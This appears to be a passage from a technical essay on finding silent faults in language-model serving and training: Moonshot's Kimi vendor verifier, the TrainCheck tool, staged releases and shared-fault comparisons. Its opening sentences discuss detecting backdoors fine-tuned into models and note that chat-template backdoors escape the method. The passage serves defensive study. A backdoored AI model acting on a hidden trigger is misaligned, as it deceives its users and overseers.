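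Probability tracking might reveal some backdoors even when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger. Fine-tuning a backdoor into a model usually changes many weights, which could slightly shift the reply to "x". Chauvin and colleagues didn't test this. The method wouldn't reveal a backdoor in a chat template, because without the trigger the model receives the same text as before.

### Moonshot's checks on Kimi services

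A model's developer can also publish tests for the companies that serve it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI releases the weights of its Kimi models, and many other companies sell access to them. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported unexpected benchmark scores. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company attributes many of these to wrong sampling settings, but also reports widespread differences between its own service and others.

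The original test, K2 Vendor Verifier, focuses on tool calls, where a model uses an external program to do something such as search the web. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends Moonshot's standard prompts to another company's service and compares the replies with those from the official service. One score measures whether the two services call tools on the same prompts, and the other is the share of calls that follow the required format.

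Both scores are necessary. In November 2025 results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the official service made 1,958 tool calls and Fireworks, another provider, made 1,703. Every call had the correct format, so the format score alone would not have shown the 13% gap. Some difference is normal, since Moonshot's own faster service made 1,984 calls.

The score for matching decisions is an F1 score:

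*F*₁ = 2*b* / (2*b* + *v* + *m*)

Here *b* is the number of prompts on which both services call a tool, *v* the number on which only the other company's service does, and *m* the number on which only Moonshot's does. Moonshot's table sets the threshold for acceptable similarity at 73%. A service that left out 42% of the official tool calls and added none would still score just over 73%. The threshold is probably this low because the test runs at temperature 1, where decisions vary between runs, but a service with a serious fault can therefore pass.

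The verifier has also helped find faults in a serving engine. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match the official service, which had made thousands of tool calls without a format error. His first results on vLLM were very different, and he used the verifier to find the causes.

Moonshot released a broader version with Kimi K2.6. It first checks that a service enforces the right sampling settings, then tests the service on reading text in pictures, answering questions about images, solving competition mathematics, calling tools and writing software. The mathematics test requires long answers, which can expose caching faults and quantization damage that don't show up in short ones. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each. Anyone with access to a service can run most of it, but the software-writing test is not public.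 Moonshot does not report a false-alarm rate, and a provider could tune its service to do well on the published prompts.

### Rules learned from healthy training runs

None of these tests can stop a faulty training run before it has produced a model. In 2022, Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on 384 graphics chips for three and a half months. Some small layers were supposed to stay identical on several chips, but a fault in DeepSpeed limited the size of their gradients on only one of those chips. The copies drifted apart for ten days with no visible effect on the loss.

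*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool for catching such faults while a model is training. It first records healthy runs, including the functions the program calls, their order, and a hash of each set of weights. It then looks for rules that held throughout, such as "these two copies are always equal" or "this function always changes the weights". It tries to work out when each rule applies, and discards the rule if it can't. During a new run, it reports any violation.

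For the BLOOM fault, TrainCheck learned the relevant rule from a run on two chips. When the researchers reproduced the fault on a small scale, the tool reported it in the third training step, one step after the fault began.

The researchers reproduced 20 silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training step. One was the data-loading fault in which several workers use the same random seed. Tools that looked for unusual loss or accuracy caught only two. TrainCheck missed a fault that stopped training too early and another that damaged saved copies of the model, because it doesn't track the values involved. It also helped find six previously unknown errors, three of which developers have fixed.

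The tool's false-positive rate on 63 training programs with no known faults stayed below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar programs, and below 5% with two or three. Its alarms can be less reliable when the programs differ more. In one real case, rules from a different kind of model produced 100 reports, 52 of which pointed to the actual fault. The researchers say the other 48 were easy to dismiss.

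How many errors TrainCheck detects depends on the examples it learns from. It caught 91% of the detectable errors after learning from two healthy runs of the same program with different settings, but 76% after learning from five randomly chosen tutorials. It usually slowed realistic training by less than 2%.

Only someone who controls the training program can use TrainCheck, because it has to insert its own code into it. It interferes with `torch.compile` and can't inspect components written in languages other than Python. It also compares numbers only by their hashes, so it can detect that two values differ but not that a loss of 3.0 should be 2.18. It would therefore probably have missed the averaging error in `transformers`, especially if the "healthy" runs had used the same faulty code.

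### Monitoring after release

Some faults appear only under real use, so many companies release a new version in stages. They give it to a small share of users, compare the results with everyone else's, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. Because both groups use the system at the same time, a holiday or a news event affects them equally.

Suppose users normally complain about 1% of answers and a faulty version raises this to 1.5%. By the same formula, detecting the rise takes about 7,700 answers from each version. A service that handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version would have enough within a day. The calculation assumes answers are independent. If a fault tends to affect whole conversations, as Claude's routing fault did, the company should count conversations or users instead, which takes longer.

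A company can also send each request to both the old and new versions and show the user only the old version's answer. The company can then compare how the two handle the same inputs without exposing users to the new version's errors, but running both requires extra computing. It is also unsafe for an agent that buys things or edits files, unless the company blocks the new version's actions.

A staged release catches a fault only if the company measures something the fault changes. LiteLLM's July fault could have gone unnoticed at every stage because the company wasn't counting cache reads. Anthropic deploys to a small group first, but this did not reveal its compiler error either. A staged release also offers little protection against credential theft, since one server running a malicious package may hold keys to the whole system.

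Model developers can give the companies that serve their models early access to a new release, so that these companies can test their systems before users arrive. Moonshot AI now does this, and plans to keep publishing each company's results afterwards.

### When the test shares the fault

A before-and-after test would miss a fault that was present from the start, but comparing the system with one that other people built can reveal it. Jiang and colleagues list several tools that run the same model in different libraries or compilers and look for disagreements. The method has also worked without special tools. Limozin and colleagues confirmed their repairs to OpenRLHF by comparing its results with verl's, and the InternVL3 user noticed poor text recognition only after trying a second serving engine.

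The comparison misses a fault in a component that both systems use. Suppose a team compares two training programs that both take their loss function from the old version of `transformers`. For the batch with a correct average loss of 2.18, both report 3.0, so the test passes. Separately written code can also contain the same mistake, as the averaging errors in OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl show.

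Evaluation software can itself be faulty. One error that Jiang and colleagues reproduced left dropout on during evaluation for some models in `transformers`. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training and should be off during testing. With it on, the same model got different scores each time. A team comparing two models with this code might have mistaken this variation for a real difference between them.

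If a team upgrades the evaluation software together with the system, a change in the scoring can cancel out a change in the answers. Teams can avoid this by pinning the evaluation software separately and using it to score both versions of the system.

A few tests should have answers that someone has worked out without the library. For the averaging error, two texts of different lengths with known losses would have been enough, since anyone with a calculator can work out the correct average.
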